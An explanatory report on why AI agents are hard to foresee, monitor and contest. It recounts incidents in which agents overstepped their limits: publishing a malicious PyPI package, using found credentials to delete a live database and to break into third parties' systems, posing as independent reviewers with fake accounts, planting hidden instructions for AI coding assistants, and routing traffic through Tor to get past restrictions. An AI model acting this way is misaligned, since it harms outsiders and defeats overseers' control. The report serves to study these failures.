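# Why AI agents are harder to foresee, monitor and contest, and what this means for influence and manipulation

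## What an AI agent is, and what it means to foresee, monitor and contest its actions

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little step-by-step human direction. A person states the outcome they want, such as a booked holiday or a working piece of software, and the agent works out how to achieve it. It searches the web, runs programs, sends messages, reads the results and changes course when something fails. Researchers have not settled on a sharper definition. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), a white paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, treats being an agent as a matter of degree. By its account, a system is more of an agent if it can handle harder goals and surroundings, adapts better to surprises and needs less supervision. Describing agents this way does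 not imply that they have minds. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 leading agents, uses words like "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation.

People who run a machine, or live with its effects, protect themselves in roughly three ways: they work out beforehand what it will do, they watch it while it runs, and they challenge the result if it hurts someone. All three are easier when a person has chosen every step. An AI agent's operator, the person or organisation that gives it a goal and sets it to work, leaves most of the steps for the agent to choose. This makes agents useful, but it also makes their actions harder to foresee, monitor and contest.

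### Who uses agents now

By late 2026, agents had become consumer products. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month, and opened them to the $20 plan on 2 December (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, and it can now sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). Dots sometimes act without a request. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot detects a price cut on a television the user bought weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

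Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, released a rival agent called Muse on 8 September. Six weeks later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up and that a quarter of them used it daily, mostly for shopping, with an average purchase of over $200. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, adds that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so the company will have a financial interest in where users spend. The number of accounts is only a rough measure of use. According to internal figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, a little over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week some weeks after the launch. Muse can also phone customer service for its user, as ABC News' *What to know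 about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) explains, so people who never signed up for an agent may have to deal with one.

Programmers use agents far more intensively. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says the average user of its programming agent Claude Code uses it for 20 hours a week. The company also found that the share of projects with signs of coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Figures for business in general are less reliable. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but that figure includes organisations that were only trying them out. Staufer and colleagues, who cite the survey, warn that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

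### The agent loop

Suppose a campaign group tells an agent to collect 10,000 signatures for a petition. The group connects its email account, its list of supporters and its social media page, sets a small budget, and leaves the rest to the agent.

The agent then works in a cycle that engineers call the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the same cycle would drive the petition campaign. First, ordinary software around the model assembles a prompt, which is text containing the goal, standing instructions, a description of the agent's surroundings and a list of available tools. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, which is an action for the software to carry out, such as running a search or sending an email. If the model requests a tool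 call, the software performs it, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message to the user instead.

The petition agent might first write a plan to draft the petition page, email existing supporters and then look for new ones. (Codex has a tool that records such a plan and updates it.) The agent sends 4,000 emails and gets 900 signatures. That number is now part of the prompt, and the agent's next plan is different. It might write to local newsletters, or send three versions of the appeal to small groups to find out which one gets the most people to sign. Each of these is a sub-task, an intermediate job that the agent, rather than anyone at the campaign group, chooses in order to reach its assigned goal.

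One request can lead to a long series of such steps; Bolin mentions hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the transcript grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that includes an encrypted item the user cannot read. Many agents also keep notes in storage outside the model, so a decision in the third week of the campaign may depend on a note from the first. An agent can also hand work to sub-agents, which have their own prompts and loops. One might approach student societies while another answers replies, and the main agent may receive only a short report from each.

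Current models usually reason in text before they answer or act, and this text is called the chain of thought. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of the 2025 survey, describes it as the usual way agents plan a complex series of actions. Overseers can read the chain of thought, but products differ in how much of it they show. Codex, for example, receives a summary, along with the reasoning itself in encrypted form.

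Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward that depends on the results, and adjusts so that actions that earn more reward become more likely. The designers specify the reward but not the method, and *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) stresses that this is true of the whole line of research. An agent may therefore already have habits that no one specified when the campaign group starts using it.

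If the group had bought a fixed program, such as mailing software, its members would have written the message, chosen the list and set the sending time themselves, and anyone could have read the settings to see what the software would do. The software would have done nothing more if only 900 people had signed. A system that runs unattended is not necessarily an agent. Chan and colleagues give the example of factory robots, many of which work for long periods without an operator but only perform their set task on the product in front of them.

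A chatbot would draft the appeal and leave the group to decide whether to send it. That decision matters for safety because, as Casper and colleagues write, chatbots often cause harm through a person who acts on their output, whereas an agent can cause it directly. In actual products, the two have become hard to tell apart. Staufer and colleagues observe that ChatGPT Agent answers questions and acts on websites in the same window, so users may not realise which of their requests will have consequences in the world.

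### Four features that increase agency

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, with no line between agents and other systems. They name four features that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination, and each can be present to a greater or lesser extent. Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system takes the topic and returns the review, so the user no longer needs to specify which papers are relevant, or is able to.

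Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without being told concretely how. For example, the goal "Collect 10,000 signatures" leaves open whether the agent may email people who have unsubscribed, offer a prize for signing, or exaggerate what will happen if the petition fails. The campaigners would immediately rule out some of these methods if the question came up, but it may not come up when an agent does the work.

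Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world with no human in between. If the petition agent sends its own emails, nobody reads a misleading one before its recipient does. An approval step reduces directness, but products usually require approval only for a narrow set of actions. Purchases through the ChatGPT feature that Ortiz describes need the user's approval. In the survey by Staufer and colleagues, the browser agents with approval steps asked only at high-risk moments such as logging in or paying, so they might not ask before emailing a stranger.

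Chan and colleagues define goal-directedness as the degree to which a system acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. The number of signatures on a petition is a crude objective of this kind, because it goes up by one whether the signer read the petition carefully or misunderstood it. A signature won by an honest appeal therefore counts the same as one won by manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement.

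Long-term planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time. The petition agent could spend two weeks giving useful answers in neighbourhood forums and post the petition only once people there trusted the account. A campaigner who read any one of those answers would find nothing wrong with it, because the agent's purpose is visible only in the whole sequence of posts.

The features matter most together. If a system can suggest a dubious tactic but not act on it, a person can ignore the suggestion. A system that can only follow a script is mostly predictable. The petition agent can find the tactic, carry it out, measure what it gained and use the result to plan the next step.

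Some critics object that describing AI systems as having agency relieves the people behind them of responsibility. Chan and colleagues agree that humans remain responsible, and compare them to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They still use the word, to counter the mistaken belief that developers fully control what their systems do. This seems right, because a campaign group can be answerable for emails it neither wrote nor expected, and it has more reason to take precautions if it knows such emails are possible.

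### Safeguards before, during and after

Foreseeability is how far people can tell, before deployment, what an agent will do, or at least what kinds of harm it may cause. Developers rely on it to decide what to test and which tools to allow, and the campaign group relies on it to decide whether to hand over its supporter list. Nobody can predict which newsletter the agent will write to, but people can still foresee that an agent rewarded for signatures might oversell the cause. There is little public evidence to base such expectations on. Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, the developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and only four agents had a safety report that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it.

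Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell, from a running agent's reasoning and actions, what it is doing and whether it is misbehaving. The overseer might be a campaigner who checks in each morning or a team at the developer. Overseers rely heavily on monitors, which are people or programs, often other AI models, that review the agent's reasoning or actions for misbehaviour. Ten of the 30 agents showed detailed traces of their actions along with a visible chain of thought, and six showed summarised reasoning. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user hit a limit. Monitoring is also of little use if the overseer can't intervene, and Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four agents that run autonomously.

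Contestability is the extent to which people affected by an agent's actions can find out about them, challenge them and have them corrected. It matters after the agent has acted, above all for third parties who neither run nor use the agent, such as the woman who signed because of a false claim or the councillor who was misquoted in an email. These people usually know the least about what happened. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclose by default that they are AI, and six agents presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Someone who thinks a volunteer wrote an agent's message has no reason to ask what system produced it.

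These figures come from public documents and correspondence with companies, not from tests of the agents, so an agent with a blank entry may still have a safeguard that its company never described. The figures also predate Dots and Muse.

The safeguards depend on one another. Monitoring requires foresight, because a monitor has to know what to look for. If the campaign group worried only about overspending, it would set an alert on the budget and miss a run of misleading emails, which cost almost nothing to send. Contesting an action requires records. The woman who signed because of a false claim can show the email she received, but she can find out whether thousands of others received it, and why the agent chose that wording, only if someone kept the logs. Her complaint can then improve foresight by alerting the developer to a kind of harm to test for next time.

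Shavit and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices only when it is too late for a refund. The developer could have made the system more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required approval for actions, the user could have withheld the power to make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Because any of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others. An approval request at the checkout would have been enough to stop the purchase, even though nobody had foreseen a plane ticket.

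## How an agent turns a goal into sub-tasks nobody specified

An agent's most surprising sub-tasks tend to appear when something goes wrong. If a step in its plan fails, the agent loop returns the failure and the goal to the model, which produces another action that might get round the problem. That action may have requirements of its own, which become further sub-tasks.

Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, built a long chain of sub-tasks during a security test, according to an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic had given the model a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to break into a fictional company's computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model read that someone at the company would periodically install a certain program that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. It decided to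 publish a malicious program there under the expected name. It needed a PyPI account to publish, an email address to open the account, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the phone number. So the model looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for online payment services.

The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, so it reached the real PyPI. The model settled on its plan within about 70 actions and published the program after roughly 1,400, once it had found an email provider that PyPI accepted. PyPI removed the program within an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes these machines all belonged to security firms that scan new software. One firm's scanner leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database.

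Each step in the chain makes sense given the step above it. But on its own, "find some cryptocurrency" has no visible connection to a fictional company's secret, and nobody planning the test would have listed it as a step.

Part of the trouble is that an agent receives obstacles and prohibitions in the same form. A broken link, a request for a password and a rule against outsiders all reach the model as text reporting that a step failed. People can usually tell whether something is broken or someone is keeping them out. Models often can too, but nothing in the agent loop requires them to stop and check.

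### Steps that serve almost any goal

A petition agent, a flat-hunting agent and an agent in a hacking exercise have quite different goals, but all three would benefit from another account, a working password, some money, or agreement from whoever controls something they need. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. The argument holds even if an agent has no desire for power, because many different actions share the same preconditions.

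The four incidents in Anthropic's tests, which involved four models, fit this modest version well. In at least three, the model used passwords or access tokens it had found along the way to get into further systems. The incidents give less support to a stronger version of the theory, which predicts that agents will also resist being stopped, because they cannot reach their goals once switched off. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and one model repeatedly tried to abandon its task.

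Consent differs from the other resources because only a person can give it. An agent may find a password in a file, but it can get a person's consent only by affecting what that person believes or wants.

### The AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it was running agents through cyber ranges, simulated networks built for hacking exercises, and asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity.

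In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort.

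That agent had not found a way into the simulated network, so it looked for one outside. It searched GitHub for words related to the exercise and found an open-source project, meaning software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The project had nothing to do with the test, but the agent apparently took it for part of the exercise and decided to slip malicious code into it to try to get it to run on its target. An outsider's change enters such a project only if a maintainer, one of the people who look after it, approves it. The agent had started with the task of retrieving data from a simulated network, and it now also had to persuade a stranger to accept its code.

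The agent created a GitHub account, proposed the change with a harmless description, researched the maintainers and emailed them under invented names. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistants that might read the project's pages. A member of the public then opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment and warned everyone that it was malware. The warning was an obstacle to approval, so the agent denied that the code was malware, edited its earlier activity to look innocent, and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that includes a summary of the agent's reasoning at this point. The agent planned to delay the second account's comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". When the comment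 appeared, the first account thanked the second for its verification. The diagram's timeline runs to 34.5 hours.

A maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, although the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where the member of the public tested the code. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on alert people, with no technical barrier as a backup.

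Agents also used what other agents had produced in their sub-tasks. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found these messages and used what it had left.

AISI discovered all this because the agent had used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around GitHub's network restrictions. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and shut down every run within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. Nobody had been monitoring the evaluation itself for out-of-scope actions, which AISI lists as one of the causes, along with the open internet connection.

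AISI also points to the agent's persistence. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and according to AISI, the deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. The task was already hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it harder by leading the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, an instruction that had not clearly been needed with earlier models.

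### Limits that nobody stated

AISI understandably left that instruction out, just as an employer does not tell a new accountant not to forge signatures. Most limits on any job go unstated, and people rely on each other to fill them in. An agent also has to fill them in, and it may do so in whatever way keeps the task going.

Claude Opus 4.7 did this in another of Anthropic's tests. It was asked to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application, but the prompt did not list the systems it was allowed to attack. After some 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the intended target, it searched more widely and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It recognised that the company's website was real but attacked anyway, downloading users' email addresses and deleting an account, because it assumed that anything with the right name that it could reach from the exercise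 must be part of the exercise. This happened in four separate runs.

Anthropic later replayed the transcript from points around the attack, changing what the model saw. With the original text, the model interacted with the real site in about 69% of replays. Adding a record that showed the business to be years old made almost no difference (67%), which is unsurprising, since the model had already accepted that the business was real. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was reading without altering anything. A note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. In a separate exchange, the model at first claimed to be authorised in 75% of its answers, but when researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The model could apparently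 apply the limit once someone raised the question, but in the replays without added cues, it questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of cases.

Explicit rules help, but Mythos 5's behaviour in the PyPI incident suggests that they can become less effective as the agent keeps working. Close to points where the model took harmful actions, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% when one of its own turns followed the reminder, and 40% when three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The experiment did not test a rule given at the start, before the agent had done anything wrong, and such a rule might last better. Still, the runs in these incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of work, so a reminder that weakens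 over three turns offers little protection.

### Training that rewards finishing

Suppose a model is repeatedly blocked while attempting a task during training. On some attempts it reports that it cannot continue and gets no reward. On others it keeps trying unusual methods, and occasionally one works and is rewarded. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to keep trying such methods when it is blocked. If the grader checks only whether the task is complete, this happens even when the designers would have forbidden the method that worked.

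This is a plausible explanation for the persistence that AISI describes, but nobody has confirmed it for these models. In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific version. They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusions allow them to finish the task, regardless of the evidence. They call their evidence relatively indirect because they had no access to details of Mythos 5's training.

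Anthropic did have that access, and its results are mixed. It found no single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Such reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on, as would be expected if the training tasks directly rewarded it. Adding more training aimed at good conduct did make it rarer. In a separate AISI analysis of cyber tests, every model tried to cheat some of the time, and more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI concluded that the details of how developers train a model matter a great deal, but it is still unclear which details matter.

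Whatever caused this persistence, it had limits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving another machine the same network address. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it with a command, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's software. The model tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it looked for other routes, broke into a machine belonging to an uninvolved third party, and read one person's private information.

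An internal research model at Anthropic lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model searched for it, concluded that the real internet was a replica, and attacked neighbouring systems that it took for other contestants' targets. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, though this may have been luck, because it backed off in only 5.5% of replays from that moment. Researchers then changed the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays from around the point where the target disappeared, it quit within four turns every time. When the replay started later, while the model was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

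So at least some of the unwanted sub-tasks came from agents that had no acceptable way to fail. Developers can fix this more easily than they can fix a model's dispositions, provided that the option to stop works and the agent has not already reasoned its way to continuing.

### Summaries that carry mistakes forward

After the software replaces a long transcript with a summary, a step called compaction, the model works from the summary, usually with no indication that it might be unreliable.

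In the AISI incident, the summaries used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and things. Whatever doubts the agent had expressed when it first met the maintainer, it apparently began the next stretch of work treating his status as settled. An operator who wrote "the maintainer is simulated" into the instructions would have made the same mistake, but a person could at least have found and corrected it there.

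Once the agent had accepted the mistaken premise, it could base other beliefs on it. Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and catalogued the bad arguments in its answers. Several were circular. In one, the model argued that the exercise must have a solution and that attacking this project was the only route left, so the project must be part of the exercise. In another, it argued that the project closely matched the exercise's theme, but it had found the project by searching for that theme. In a few answers, it cited messages it had posted itself. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue.

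The summaries probably did less damage than this suggests. When the researchers replaced the misleading words with neutral ones, Mythos 5 still continued its attack in simulated replays. Anthropic's PyPI transcript, which was compacted twice, also shows that a summary can either weaken or strengthen a model's recognition that it may be affecting real systems. Anthropic paused that transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. By the 250th action, long before any compaction, the figure had already dropped to around 15%. After the first summary it fell to nearly zero and stayed there while the model published its malicious program. After the second it rose to about 40%. Compaction seems to have preserved, and later partly reversed, a belief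 that real systems were not at risk, which the model's own activity had produced.

### Whether the tests were to blame

Anyone who removes a hacking agent's filters, connects it to the internet and gives it a task with no permitted solution can expect it to break the rules. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given AISI's settings. AISI agrees that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, and Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended.

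The objection explains how the agents were able to reach outsiders, but it is weaker at explaining why they attacked them. AISI reports that in some runs the agent took unsanctioned action even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompts cannot be the whole cause. The settings alone also don't easily explain the differences between models. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. Some of those five may have lacked the skill, and the faulty prompts may not have been spread evenly, but a gap of that size suggests that something about Mythos 5 contributed. AISI's later experiments in simulated challenges also found large differences between models.

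Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents. AISI had enabled internet access on purpose, he said, while Anthropic and Meta had done so by accident, and OpenAI's agents had found their own way out of containment.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that this description gave too much weight to the models' stated beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

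These runs can't tell us how often agents misbehave in general. There were only a few, they were unusual in that the agents had been told to break into something, and Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use. But agents can also be given impossible tasks outside badly built tests. Fewer than 10,000 people might be willing to sign the petition after an honest description of it. An agent working for that campaign would then be in much the same position as AISI's agent with the faulty prompt, even though nobody had made a mistake.

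### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms and similar businesses use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which its customers depended on, along with the backups stored beside it. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the data with a single command in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

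The agent had been doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system that programmers use for testing. As Botcrawl retells Crane's account, the agent ran into a problem with a credential. It then searched through files unrelated to its task, found an access token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and used the token to delete the wrong storage volume. Again, the agent responded to an obstacle by searching for access, and it treated whatever the access allowed as permitted.

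VPN Central reports that the agent, when asked to explain itself, wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, run a destructive command without permission, and not understood the command beforehand. The headline word "confessed" makes this explanation sound more reliable than it is. A model asked to account for a disaster will produce an explanation that fits, but it need not describe what led to the command, so the sequence of actions is better evidence.

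The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, and business effectively stopped for some of PocketOS's clients. Railway eventually recovered the data. Its founder said the command had gone through an outdated part of its system, which the company has since patched.

Permissive settings contributed here too. The token gave the agent far more power than the task needed, Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and the backups were stored with the data they were meant to protect. Crane puts much of the blame on failures by the two companies whose products he was using. But PocketOS had given the agent an ordinary programming job, not a test of how far it would go, and when the credential failed, the agent could have stopped and asked for one that worked.

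## Why an agent's course is hard to predict

PocketOS could safely have predicted that its coding agent would try to finish its programming job, but had little reason to expect the agent to delete a live database on the way. Similarly, the agents in the security tests kept pursuing the data named in their instructions, by routes the testers had not expected.

### Predictable ends, unpredictable means

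The standard example of this pattern is a strong chess program. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, built it to win but could not say which moves it would make. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI theory and mathematics, explains why. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by copying them, so people who build a program that plays better than they do cannot predict its moves unaided. They can still predict that it will win, and they become more confident of this as the program improves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this combination after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to imagine minds greater than one's own.

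The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the method behind such forecasts the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer ignores its circuits, treats it as if it wanted to win and understood the position, and asks what a sensible player would do. In the same way, the campaigners can expect the petition agent to seek signatures by whatever route seems to work, without supposing that it really wants anything.

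Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) presents a proof that no person can precisely and consistently predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any human. Anyone who could predict them could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. The proof covers only systems smarter than any person, and it does not rule out less exact prediction. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which reproduces the proof, concedes that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance. The proof also has a gap, because someone with a copy of the system might predict a decision by running the copy, without being any smarter.

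This argument does little to explain the July attack on the open-source project. Submitting malicious code under a false name is a familiar trick, which a competent security specialist could have listed among the things a hacking agent might try. But nobody knew whether this agent would try it, when, or against whom. An agent can be unpredictable in this way without being smarter than its overseers.

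The chess example also makes unpredictable means look more harmless than they are. Deep Blue could only make legal moves, and its programmers were happy with any legal move that helped it win. An agent on the internet isn't limited to actions its users would accept. The campaigners may be sure that their agent will seek signatures and still not know whether it will lie to get them, which is what they most need to know. Even the outcome is less certain than in chess. The project never accepted Mythos 5's code, and according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent kept attacking until it reached the run's text limit. A forecast that it would keep trying would have been more accurate than a forecast that it would succeed.

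### Small chances over many steps

Suppose that at each step an agent has a 0.5% chance of doing something its operator would find surprising and unwelcome. Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one such surprise is about 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Over 1,400 steps, roughly the number Mythos 5 took before it published its malicious program on PyPI, the chance is 99.9%. To bring the risk over 200 steps down to 1%, a developer would have to cut the risk at each step to about one in 20,000.

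This calculation unrealistically assumes that every step carries the same risk, whatever happened before. In the AISI incident, one agent took most of the unsanctioned actions, and the great majority of runs had none. When surprises cluster like this, fewer runs go wrong than the formula predicts, but those that do can go wrong many times.

Testing can miss rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, 300 independent tests will still show no failures about 5% of the time. A developer who sees no failures in 300 tests therefore can't confidently rule out a rate near 1%, which would produce about 10,000 failures in a million runs. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests without a failure.

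Small trials can miss even common behaviour. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or 21%. If that was its true rate, a trial of ten runs would miss the behaviour about one time in ten. But 43 runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the result is also compatible with a true rate of around 11%, at which a trial of ten runs would miss the behaviour about three times in ten.

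These calculations also assume that the tests resemble the situations the agent will meet later. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. (The search missed a fourth incident, which came to light later.) When the company rebuilt features of these incidents as a simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The simulation pushed the model towards misbehaviour, so 82% is probably too high for any fixed environment. Still, a rare situation in which misbehaviour was common would explain most of the difference between the two rates. A developer could run thousands of ordinary tests without creating that situation.

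### AISI's 100 simulated scenarios

In AISI's follow-up study, Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the July attack was a one-off. They used an automated process to write 100 varied scenarios, each of which gave an agent a hacking challenge with a clearly stated target. The agent began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, much as it would partway through a long task. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the outside world by inventing the results of the agent's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers recorded how far each agent went towards attacking someone outside the exercise, from looking into a third party, to creating a fake identity, to trying to deliver malicious code.

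All eight models frequently investigated outsiders, but they differed enormously in how often they attempted delivery.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
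| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The zero for Opus 5.5 is more reassuring than the zero for GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be hard to carry out, so it might have attacked if doing so had been easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task, and it was the only model that never developed and tested an attack on an outsider. But its 300 runs without an attack are still consistent with an attack rate near 1%, and perhaps higher, because they repeated the same 100 scenarios three times. The classification of reasons is also rough, since many transcripts contained a mixture.

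Practical barriers are a weak safeguard because better models overcome them. The delivery rate was 0% for GPT-5.5, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell to 1% or less in later releases. (The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since the model ran out of room for text in 153 of 200 runs.) The researchers suggest that growing capability partly explains the increases, and warn that such attacks could become more frequent if developers don't fix the underlying problem.

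Measured rates of misconduct depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's own simulation, Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, while their delivery rates at AISI were 1% and 0.3%. The two organisations counted different things. Anthropic counted any run in which the model faked an identity, deceived a person, planted malicious material or broke into someone's system, and the model that ran its simulation actively tried to draw out bad conduct. Mythos 5.1 also behaved quite differently across Anthropic's own tests. It almost never tried to break out of its restricted environment in a set of programming tasks that could prompt a model to do so. Both organisations found Mythos 5 to be the worst model in the hacking scenarios, which is useful for anyone choosing between models. An operator can't tell from either set of percentages how often an agent will misbehave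 on an ordinary working day.

### The gap between what models said and what they did

An operator might try to predict an agent's actions by asking it what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this on the July incident. They returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications to the summary it was working from. These indicated, for example, that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it whether continuing would harm a real person.

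With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they then added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs.

The researchers find those three runs concerning, but the instruction stopped the attack in the other 22. A direct prohibition worked far better than 16 clarifications from which the model could have inferred the same limit, so it is worth writing down even limits that seem obvious.

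Other models showed the gap too. Of the seven in the main comparison, only Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The other six often attacked in conditions where, if asked, they said it would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Anthropic describes a similar inconsistency in a business simulation, where Claude Fable 5 found justifications for price-fixing after earlier calling it unethical.

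One possible explanation is that training in good conduct carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though AISI could not check this. Whatever the cause, a campaigner who asks the petition agent whether it would ever mislead a supporter, and gets a firm no, learns more about how it answers questions than about how it will behave when signatures stop coming in.

### Models that recognise a test

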